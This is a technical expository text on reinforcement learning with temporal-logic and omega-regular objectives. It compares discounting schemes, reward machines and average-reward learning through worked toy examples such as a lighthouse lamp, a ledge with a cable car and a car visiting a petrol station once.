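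It can still choose wrongly when a formula requires something to happen infinitely often. Suppose a lighthouse must satisfy □◇ flash, and its keeper can install one of two lamps. The sturdy lamp works with probability 0.9, and if it works, it flashes at every step forever. The fragile lamp always works at first but burns out with probability x after each flash. For every positive x, the sturdy lamp satisfies the formula with probability 0.9 and the fragile lamp with probability 0. The sturdy lamp also reaches the final state with probability 0.9, but the fragile lamp reaches it with probability

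(1 − λ)/(1 − λ(1 − x)).

With λ = 0.99 and x = 0.001, this is 0.91, so the method installs the lamp that is certain to burn out. With λ = 0.999 it is 0.50, and the method chooses correctly. Alur and colleagues point out that every environment has a threshold for λ above which the method is correct, but the threshold depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In practice, people use a large default.

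A large λ slows learning. At λ = 0.999, a working lamp flashes 1,000 times on average before the run reaches the final state. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) addresses this delay, which otherwise requires long training episodes. In the version that Alur and colleagues describe, the agent receives rewards along the way, and the discount factor is below 1, except that steps with zero reward may go undiscounted. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) belongs to the same family of methods, which discount only at accepting events.

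If each flash earns 1 − γ and only flashes are discounted, the sturdy lamp has value 0.9 and the fragile lamp has value (1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − x)). These are the same values as before, with γ in place of λ. The rewards now arrive earlier, but the wrong lamp still has the higher value when x is small enough.

A 2020 method by Bozkurt and colleagues uses one discount factor at accepting states and a larger one elsewhere, both below 1. Waiting on the ledge then loses value, so the agent jumps if ε is small enough, but Yang proves that the objective is PAC-learnable. If waiting is undiscounted, the objective has the same values on the ledge as ◇ goal and, like ◇ goal, has no such guarantee. No choice of discounting avoids both problems, because no learner can find a nearly best policy for every ε from a bounded number of samples.

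A more recent theorem in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) states that, under an assumption common in this literature, a policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The ledge example shows that this guarantee can't hold for all transition probabilities if every step has a discount factor below some fixed number less than 1. The thesis also describes guarantees for LTL in continuous state and action spaces as an open problem.

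### Assumptions about the environment

A learner can also get a guarantee for the original formula if it knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose the bound is 0.001. If a cable car exists, the chance of seeing none in 2,995 waits is below 5%. After that many waits without one, the learner can conclude, with that risk of error, that ε is 0 and recommend the jump.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) points out that earlier PAC guarantees for LTL rely on three quantities that are typically unknown: the smallest transition probability, the mixing time (roughly, how long a run takes to settle into its long-run behaviour) and an expected distance. An algorithm can instead report a bound on its error. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 method that takes a time budget and returns a policy with such a bound, but the bound may be 1, which gives no information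 about the policy.

Work on narrower classes of tasks continues. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) covers formulas that require something to happen infinitely often, subject to a constraint, and leaves general ω-regular objectives to future work. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) restricts the environment instead. MEC stands for maximal end component, where an end component is a set of states in which the agent can choose to stay forever.

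The ledge is an end component exactly when ε = 0, which causes trouble for methods that learn values without discounting. The best probability V of getting across from the ledge must satisfy V = max(0.9, ε + (1 − ε)V). For positive ε the only solution is 1. At ε = 0 the equation reduces to V = max(0.9, V), which every value from 0.9 to 1 satisfies. A learner that starts with the optimistic estimate V = 1 therefore never lowers it, and may keep waiting for a cable car that doesn't exist. Ruling out such components doesn't restore the PAC guarantee. In Yang and colleagues' pair of environments, the agent always leaves the starting state eventually, but the number of samples needed still has no bound.

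A weaker guarantee requires only that the values of the learner's policies approach the best value as the number of samples grows without limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* seeks this guarantee for formulas that require reaching a goal, and argues that any algorithm for such formulas yields one for LTL. It cites Le and colleagues as the only researchers to have achieved this guarantee for LTL before, which they did using limit averages.

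On the ledge, a simple learner meets this standard. It keeps testing the wait action, recommends jumping until it first sees a cable car, and recommends waiting from then on. If ε is 0, its recommendation is always right. If ε is positive, it eventually sees a cable car with probability 1, and its recommendation is right from then on. But if ε is one in a billion, this takes a billion tests on average, and until then the tests can't establish whether jumping is the right recommendation.

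## Visiting a petrol station exactly once: turning a formula into a limit average by adding memory

On the ledge, a single limit-average reward gave the right choice for every probability of a cable car, which no discounted reward could do. But "eventually goal" is easy to express as a limit average because the agent stays on the far side once it gets there, so its current state shows whether it has succeeded. For many formulas the current state doesn't show this, and the reward has to depend on past states too.

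The running example in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* is an autonomous car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, to save time or petrol. The environment is deterministic, the car starts on the road, and there are three transitions:

- drive: (road, drive, road)
- visit: (road, turn, station)
- return: (station, turn, road)

The car can't stay at the station. The formula is

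¬visit U (visit ∧ ○□ ¬visit),

which requires no visit until one visit, and none from the next step on. A car that turns off once, returns and then drives forever satisfies it with probability 1.

### Two proofs that a Markov reward fails

Le and colleagues prove in Proposition 4 that, for every Markov reward, at least one policy with the best limit average violates the formula. Every run that satisfies the formula consists of some driving, one visit, one return, and then driving forever, so its average under any Markov reward R is R(drive). A car that never leaves the road has the same average. The best policies for R therefore either include never visiting the station or include no satisfying policy. This holds even if the designer knows every transition probability.

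The visit has a long-run frequency of 0, like the robot's crash on the first step. A discounted reward could penalise the crash, but neither kind of reward can express this task. In a finite environment, every Markov reward has an optimal stationary policy, whether the rewards are discounted or averaged. A stationary policy for the car is the probability v of turning off the road. If v is 0, the car never visits the station. If v is positive, the car keeps returning to the road and eventually turns off again, so with probability 1 it visits infinitely often. Every stationary policy therefore satisfies the formula with probability 0, including at least one optimal policy for any Markov reward.

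The ordering test for stationary policies does not detect this problem. All stationary policies tie under the formula, so a reward that is always 0 reproduces their ordering exactly. The test leaves out policies with memory, which are the only ones that can do the task.

### A machine that counts visits

A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives out rewards. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. In the version that Le and colleagues use, it has four parts:

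- a finite set U of machine states
- a start state u₀ in U
- an update function δᵤ(u, t), which gives the next machine state when the machine reads transition t in state u
- a reward function δᵣ(u, t), which gives the reward for transition t in state u

A Markov reward is a reward machine with only one state. Three states are enough for the petrol station. Each cell of the table gives the reward and the next machine state.

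| Machine state | drive | visit | return |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no visit yet | 0, u₀ | 0, u₁ | cannot occur |
| u₁: one visit | 1, u₁ | 0, u₂ | 0, u₁ |
| u₂: two or more visits | 0, u₂ | 0, u₂ | 0, u₂ |

If the car drives for one step, visits the station, returns and then drives forever, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on, and their limit average is 1. A run with no visit, or with more than one, has a limit average of 0. The limit average of any policy, with or without memory, is therefore the probability that it satisfies the formula, so in this example the machine's rewards order all policies as the formula does.

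The policy needs the same memory as the reward. We usually provide it by treating each pair of location and machine state as one state of a larger environment. The reward is Markov in this environment, so some stationary policy is best, namely the one that turns off at (road, u₀) and drives at (road, u₁). We can then use any algorithm for Markov rewards to search for it.

The robot at the gate needs only two machine states, one before a crash and one after, with a reward of −1 for every step after a crash. The designer no longer has to split the dock into damaged and undamaged versions.

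### From any formula to a machine

The designer built the counting machine by hand. Alur and colleagues had asked whether a general procedure exists, and Le and colleagues proved that one does (Theorem 12). Their translation turns ω-regular specifications, which include all LTL formulas, into limit-average reward machines while preserving optimality. The construction is easier to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities.

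It starts from the product of the environment and an automaton for the formula. A product state is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state, and each environment transition updates both. The automaton for the petrol station has states q₀, q₁ and q₂, which count visits like the machine above. It accepts runs that visit q₁ infinitely often. A policy satisfies the formula with the same probability in the product as in the original environment.

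The next step is to find the end components of the product. An end component is a set of product states with a choice of one or more actions in each. While the agent takes only these actions, it can never leave the set, and it can get from any state in the set to any other. The car's product has five: driving at (road, q₀), driving at (road, q₁), driving at (road, q₂), going back and forth between road and station in q₂, and the last two combined. (In the paper's list, the station is missing from the components that need it.)

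With probability 1, the state–action pairs that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component. The run satisfies the formula if that component is accepting, meaning that for some pair (Aᵢ, Rᵢ) of the automaton, the component contains a state in Aᵢ and none in Rᵢ. The car's only accepting end component is driving at (road, q₁).

Paying 1 for every step the agent spends in an accepting end component can reward a policy that violates the formula. Le and colleagues show this with an example that fits the car's environment. Suppose the formula is □◇ visit, which requires the car to visit the station infinitely often. Road and station, with all their actions, then form an accepting end component. A car that drives forever never leaves this component, so it would earn 1 at every step without ever visiting the station.

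They give reward only for accepting simple end components, which allow exactly one action in each state. In the simple component for □◇ visit, the only action allowed at the road and at the station is to turn. Every accepting end component contains a simple one. To find it, we pick a state with more than one allowed action, keep one that starts a path to an accepting state, delete another, and remove any states that can no longer be reached. We repeat this until each state has only one action.

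The designer lists simple components that together cover every state belonging to any simple component. If a state belongs to several on the list, the machine uses the first. The machine tracks the automaton's state and gives a reward of 1 for each step in a chosen component. If the agent takes an action other than the component's action for that state, the machine moves permanently to a state where every reward is 0.

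Two inequalities show that this works. Let J(π) be the machine's limit average under policy π, and let P(π) be the probability that π satisfies the formula.

1. J(π) ≤ P(π) for every policy π. Each run has an average of 0 or 1, and with probability 1 a run that averages 1 has settled in an accepting component.
2. For every policy π there is a policy π′ with P(π) ≤ J(π′). The policy π′ copies π until the run reaches a chosen component and then takes that component's actions forever.

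If π* has the highest limit average, then P(π*) ≥ J(π*) ≥ J(π′) ≥ P(π) for any other policy π, so π* is also best for the formula. By the same inequalities, a policy whose limit average is within 0.01 of the highest satisfies the formula with a probability within 0.01 of the best.

### When even the possible transitions are unknown

A learner usually doesn't know which transitions are possible. Suppose a lighthouse must satisfy □◇ flash and its keeper must permanently choose one of two lamps. With probability p, the steady lamp flashes at every step, and otherwise it stays dark forever. The slow lamp flashes with probability ε at each step, so it satisfies the formula with probability 1 if ε is positive, but never if ε is 0.

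No limit-average Markov reward ranks the two lamps correctly for all p and ε. At p = 1 and ε = 0, the steady lamp must have the higher average, so its flash must have a higher reward than a dark step of the slow lamp. If p then drops slightly below 1 and ε rises slightly above 0, the averages hardly change and the steady lamp's is still higher, although the slow lamp is now better. Le and colleagues use an environment of this kind to show that memory is necessary even for formulas whose truth doesn't depend on any finite beginning of the run.

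A machine can solve the problem by giving a reward of 0 at each step until the slow lamp has flashed and gone dark again, and a reward of 1 at each step after that. The limit average is then 0 if ε = 0 and 1 if ε is positive, because a finite number of steps with no reward doesn't affect the limit average.

The general machine extends this idea to all transitions. Its state consists of the automaton's state q, a flag that is on or off, and the set E of product transitions seen so far. At each step, the machine finds the accepting simple end components as if E contained every possible transition. It gives a reward of 1 if the flag is on and the current product state lies in one of these components. The flag turns off when a transition already in E departs from the component's action, and turns on again when a transition not yet in E occurs.

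The machine can give undeserved rewards for a while. A lamp that burns out with probability one in a million looks permanent until it fails, and the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step before that. But a run that stays in a component repeats the same actions forever, so with probability 1 every possible outcome eventually occurs. The undeserved rewards therefore stop after finitely many steps and don't affect the limit average. It was useless for the robot's crash because early events don't change it, but here that property is an advantage.

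The machine needs only one more state than the automaton if the possible transitions are known. Otherwise it needs a state for every set E, and the number of sets is exponential in the number of product transitions. For example, two environment states, two actions and three automaton states allow 24 product transitions, which gives 2²⁴ sets, or about 17 million, for a task that a designer can encode by hand in three states. A program can create these states when they are first reached, but the agent must still learn what to do in each one.

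Theorem 12 is consistent with an earlier result by Alur and colleagues, who proved that LTL has no optimality-preserving translation into limit-average reward machines that read only the labels of transitions. The machines of Le and colleagues read the transitions themselves. The lamps suggest why this matters. A lamp that has flashed and is now dark may be resting or burnt out, and the label is "dark" in both cases. A machine that reads the lamp's state can give a reward for resting, a state from which it has recorded a flash, and no reward for a burnt-out lamp.

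### Best policies carry over, but the ordering does not

We can learn little from the translation about policies that aren't best. The table compares the formula □◇ visit with the machine built from its simple component, assuming the designer knows the possible transitions.

| Policy | Probability of □◇ visit | Machine's limit average |
|---|---|---|
| Turn at every step | 1 | 1 |
| Drive for one step between visits | 1 | 0 |
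| Toss a coin once, then turn at every step or drive forever | ½ | ½ |
| Drive forever | 0 | 0 |

A car that drives for one step between visits satisfies the formula with certainty, but it scores 0 because it has left the chosen component. That is the same score as a car that never visits the station, and lower than that of a car that fails half the time. A stationary policy that turns off the road with probability 0.99 also scores 0, because it eventually drives on instead. By the first inequality, a policy with a high score must be good, but one with a low score may be good or bad. This is a drawback for an agent that has only partly learned the task.

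No other construction could fix this for policies with memory, because the earlier proof that no deterministic limit-average automaton can test □◇ run also applies to □◇ visit. A machine that gives a reward of 1 per step after the first visit preserves the ordering among stationary policies in this environment, but it gives just as much reward to a car with memory that visits once and never again as to one that keeps visiting.

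### Learning in the limit

Theorem 12 turns a formula into a limit average, which the agent must then maximise in an unknown environment. Earlier convergence proofs for average-reward algorithms relied on assumptions that the product often violates, such as that every state can be reached from every other. For instance, once the car has visited the petrol station twice, it can never return to a product state where the count is one.

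In round k, the algorithm of Le and colleagues runs a standard learner on a discounted problem with γ = 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a permitted failure probability of 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. As γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value times 1 − γ approaches its limit average. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so the highest limit average exceeds the next highest by some positive gap. Once γ is close enough to 1 and the tolerance is small enough, no policy with a lower limit average is within the tolerance of optimal.

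Theorem 16 states that, with probability 1, the algorithm returns a policy with the highest limit average in every round from some round k₀ onward. Theorem 18 combines this with the translation, so an agent can learn in the limit the best policy for any LTL or ω-regular specification. This settled another open problem from Alur and colleagues.

The theorem holds only if the learner returns deterministic policies, a condition that the paper doesn't state. The key lemma covers all stationary policies, but its proof treats them as a finite set, and the lemma is false for policies that choose actions at random. In the room with the locking door, let each step in the room earn a reward of 1. In round 100, γ is 0.99 and staying forever has a discounted value of 100. A policy that leaves with probability one in a million at each step has a discounted value of 99.990, which is within the tolerance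 of 0.01, but its limit average is 0. In every round k, a policy that leaves with probability 1/k³ at each step is also within the tolerance and has a limit average of 0. A learner can always meet the missing condition by choosing a deterministic policy that is best in its estimated model.

The round k₀ exists, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the environment. On the ledge, with a reward of 1 for each step on the far side, waiting is optimal in the discounted problem only when k exceeds 9/ε − 9. Even if the learner solves every round perfectly, the first such round is 8,992 for ε = 0.001 and near nine billion for ε of one in a billion. Nobody can tell from the output whether the algorithm has reached k₀. Neither LTL nor limit averages have a guarantee with a bounded number of samples, so no improvement to the algorithm could remove this uncertainty in general.

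*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) criticises this approach because the discount factors have no direct connection to the environment and so don't explain when the right policy emerges. Its own algorithm uses no rewards and handles formulas that require reaching a goal. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ, and it aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. On the ledge with ε = 0.001, the assumption becomes true at stage 10. By then the tolerance is far below 0.1, the difference between waiting and jumping, so each stage from then on has a probability of at least 0.999 of recommending waiting.

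The later stages require a lot of simulation, though. The proof uses a lower bound on the chance that one simulated run includes the rarest transition. With three states, two actions and fully random exploration, the bound at stage 10 is about one in 8.6 billion. The actual chance is much higher on the ledge, but the proof must cover the worst environment of that size.

Theorem 16 of Le and colleagues, as printed, guarantees exactly optimal policies from some round on. The paper gives the same kind of guarantee but presents its own as stronger, claiming that Le and colleagues prove only that the policies' values approach the best value. The newer analysis adds a description of when that round occurs, in terms of the environment's smallest transition probability and the gap between the best policies and the rest.

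In tests on nine standard benchmarks with ten trials each, a practical version of the 2026 algorithm reached its final success rate at a median of stage 2. In the dining philosophers benchmark, the upper and lower bounds on the best possible value began to converge only around stage 16, so an agent may have the best policy long before it has evidence that the policy is best. Early success isn't impressive in the Zeroconf benchmark, however, because the best achievable probability is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal.

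### One endless run without restarts

These algorithms learn from a simulator, which can restart whenever a run gets stuck. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) study an agent that learns during a single endless run. Their learner, Differential Q-learning, estimates the best average reward and scores each action by how much better or worse it does than that estimate. The algorithm's convergence proof requires a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

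The road and the station form a communicating environment, but their product with the counting automaton is not communicating, because the count never goes down. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add a reset action, which carries a penalty and returns the automaton to its start state without moving the agent. A reset erases the automaton's record of the past, so it is harmless only if the past can't affect whether the formula holds. For this reason, they restrict the method to absolute liveness formulas, which remain true of a run when any finite beginning is added in front of it.

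A satisfiable formula φ has this property exactly when it is equivalent to ◇φ. The formulas □◇ visit and ◇□ drive qualify, but "exactly one visit" does not, because an extra visit at the beginning makes two. A designer could use ◇φ instead, which always qualifies, but that changes the task. If φ is the petrol-station formula, ◇φ is true whenever the number of visits is finite and at least one, so a car that visits 50 times and then never again satisfies it.

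This method also doesn't apply to the ledge example, because a fall is irreversible and the environment is therefore not communicating. In a communicating environment, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness formula is either 0 or 1, so the agent never has to weigh a sure route against a gamble.

Accepting transitions earn 1, each reset earns a negative reward c, and everything else earns 0. Kazemi and colleagues prove that if c is negative enough, every stationary policy that earns the highest average reward in the product also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. How negative c must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the designer again has to guess its value. Kazemi and colleagues set c to −1 in eight of their ten benchmarks, −2 in one and −150 in the other.

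The guarantee doesn't extend to policies with unlimited memory. Suppose the formula is ◇□ drive, and a car drives for one step, visits the station, resets, drives for two steps, visits, resets, and so on with ever longer drives. Its average is as high as that of a car that drives forever, but it violates the formula. Le and colleagues avoid this problem with a machine under which no policy's average can exceed its probability of satisfying the formula.

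Kazemi and colleagues compare their method with two that rely on discounting: Hahn and colleagues' conversion to reaching a single final state, and Bozkurt and colleagues' method with two discount factors. In single endless runs, they tried 200 random settings for each method on each benchmark, with 10 million steps per setting. On many benchmarks, neither older method found a satisfying policy under any setting, while the new method always found one under at least some settings.

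They then let the older methods restart the environment and tuned all three by hand. The table gives training times in seconds, averaged over five runs, for half of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Product states | Kazemi and colleagues, no restarts | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
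| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

Each of the three methods was the fastest on three of the ten benchmarks, and all three tied on the remaining one. The new method was the slowest on the two largest products. Its training times are no better overall, so its advantage is that it works without restarts.

### A formula first and an average second

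A designer may also want a policy that satisfies a formula to earn a high average of a separate reward. Kazemi and colleagues give the formula strict priority, so the agent should find a policy with the highest average reward among those with the highest probability of satisfying the formula.

The best policy may then need infinite memory, as with frequency formulas. Suppose the car must satisfy □◇ visit and gets a reward of 1 for each step of driving. If it drives for k steps between visits, its average reward is k/(k + 2), because visiting and returning take two steps with no reward. The average is 0.99 when k = 198 and keeps rising with k, but a car that never visits violates the formula. To average 1 and still visit infinitely often, the car has to make its drives longer and longer.

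Their machine approximates this with one extra bit of memory. While the bit is 0, the agent earns the ordinary reward, and at each step the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β. While it is 1, the agent receives a penalty at every step, large enough that the step is worse than any with the bit at 0. An accepting transition, here a visit to the petrol station, sets the bit back to 0. The agent can also reset the bit or the automaton for a large penalty. The agent therefore earns the ordinary reward most of the time, but must occasionally show that it can still satisfy the formula.

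For the car, the best policy under this machine drives while the bit is 0 and turns off as soon as it is 1. Its average driving reward is (1 − β)/(1 + β), which is 0.905 for β = 0.05 and 0.998 for β = 0.001. Kazemi and colleagues prove that for any tolerance, a small enough β and large enough penalties give a finite-memory policy that satisfies the formula with the highest probability and whose average is within that tolerance of the best.

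To reach the best average exactly, they keep the learned policy and let β shrink towards 0 as the run continues. Their theorem allows any sequence that tends to 0, but the formula fails if β shrinks too fast. If β is 1/(i + 1)² at step i, the probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the bit changes only finitely often and the car eventually stops visiting the station. With 1/(i + 1), the sum is infinite, the visits never stop, and the average still approaches 1.

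They tested the combination on seven small environments with 2 to 28 states. In all seven, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1. In an environment much like the car's, the average reward was 0.999 out of a possible 1. Their default β of 0.05, if kept fixed, would not allow an average that high, so they presumably lowered β after training. In the other six, the best possible average was 0, and the learned policies' averages ranged from −0.100 to 0.004.
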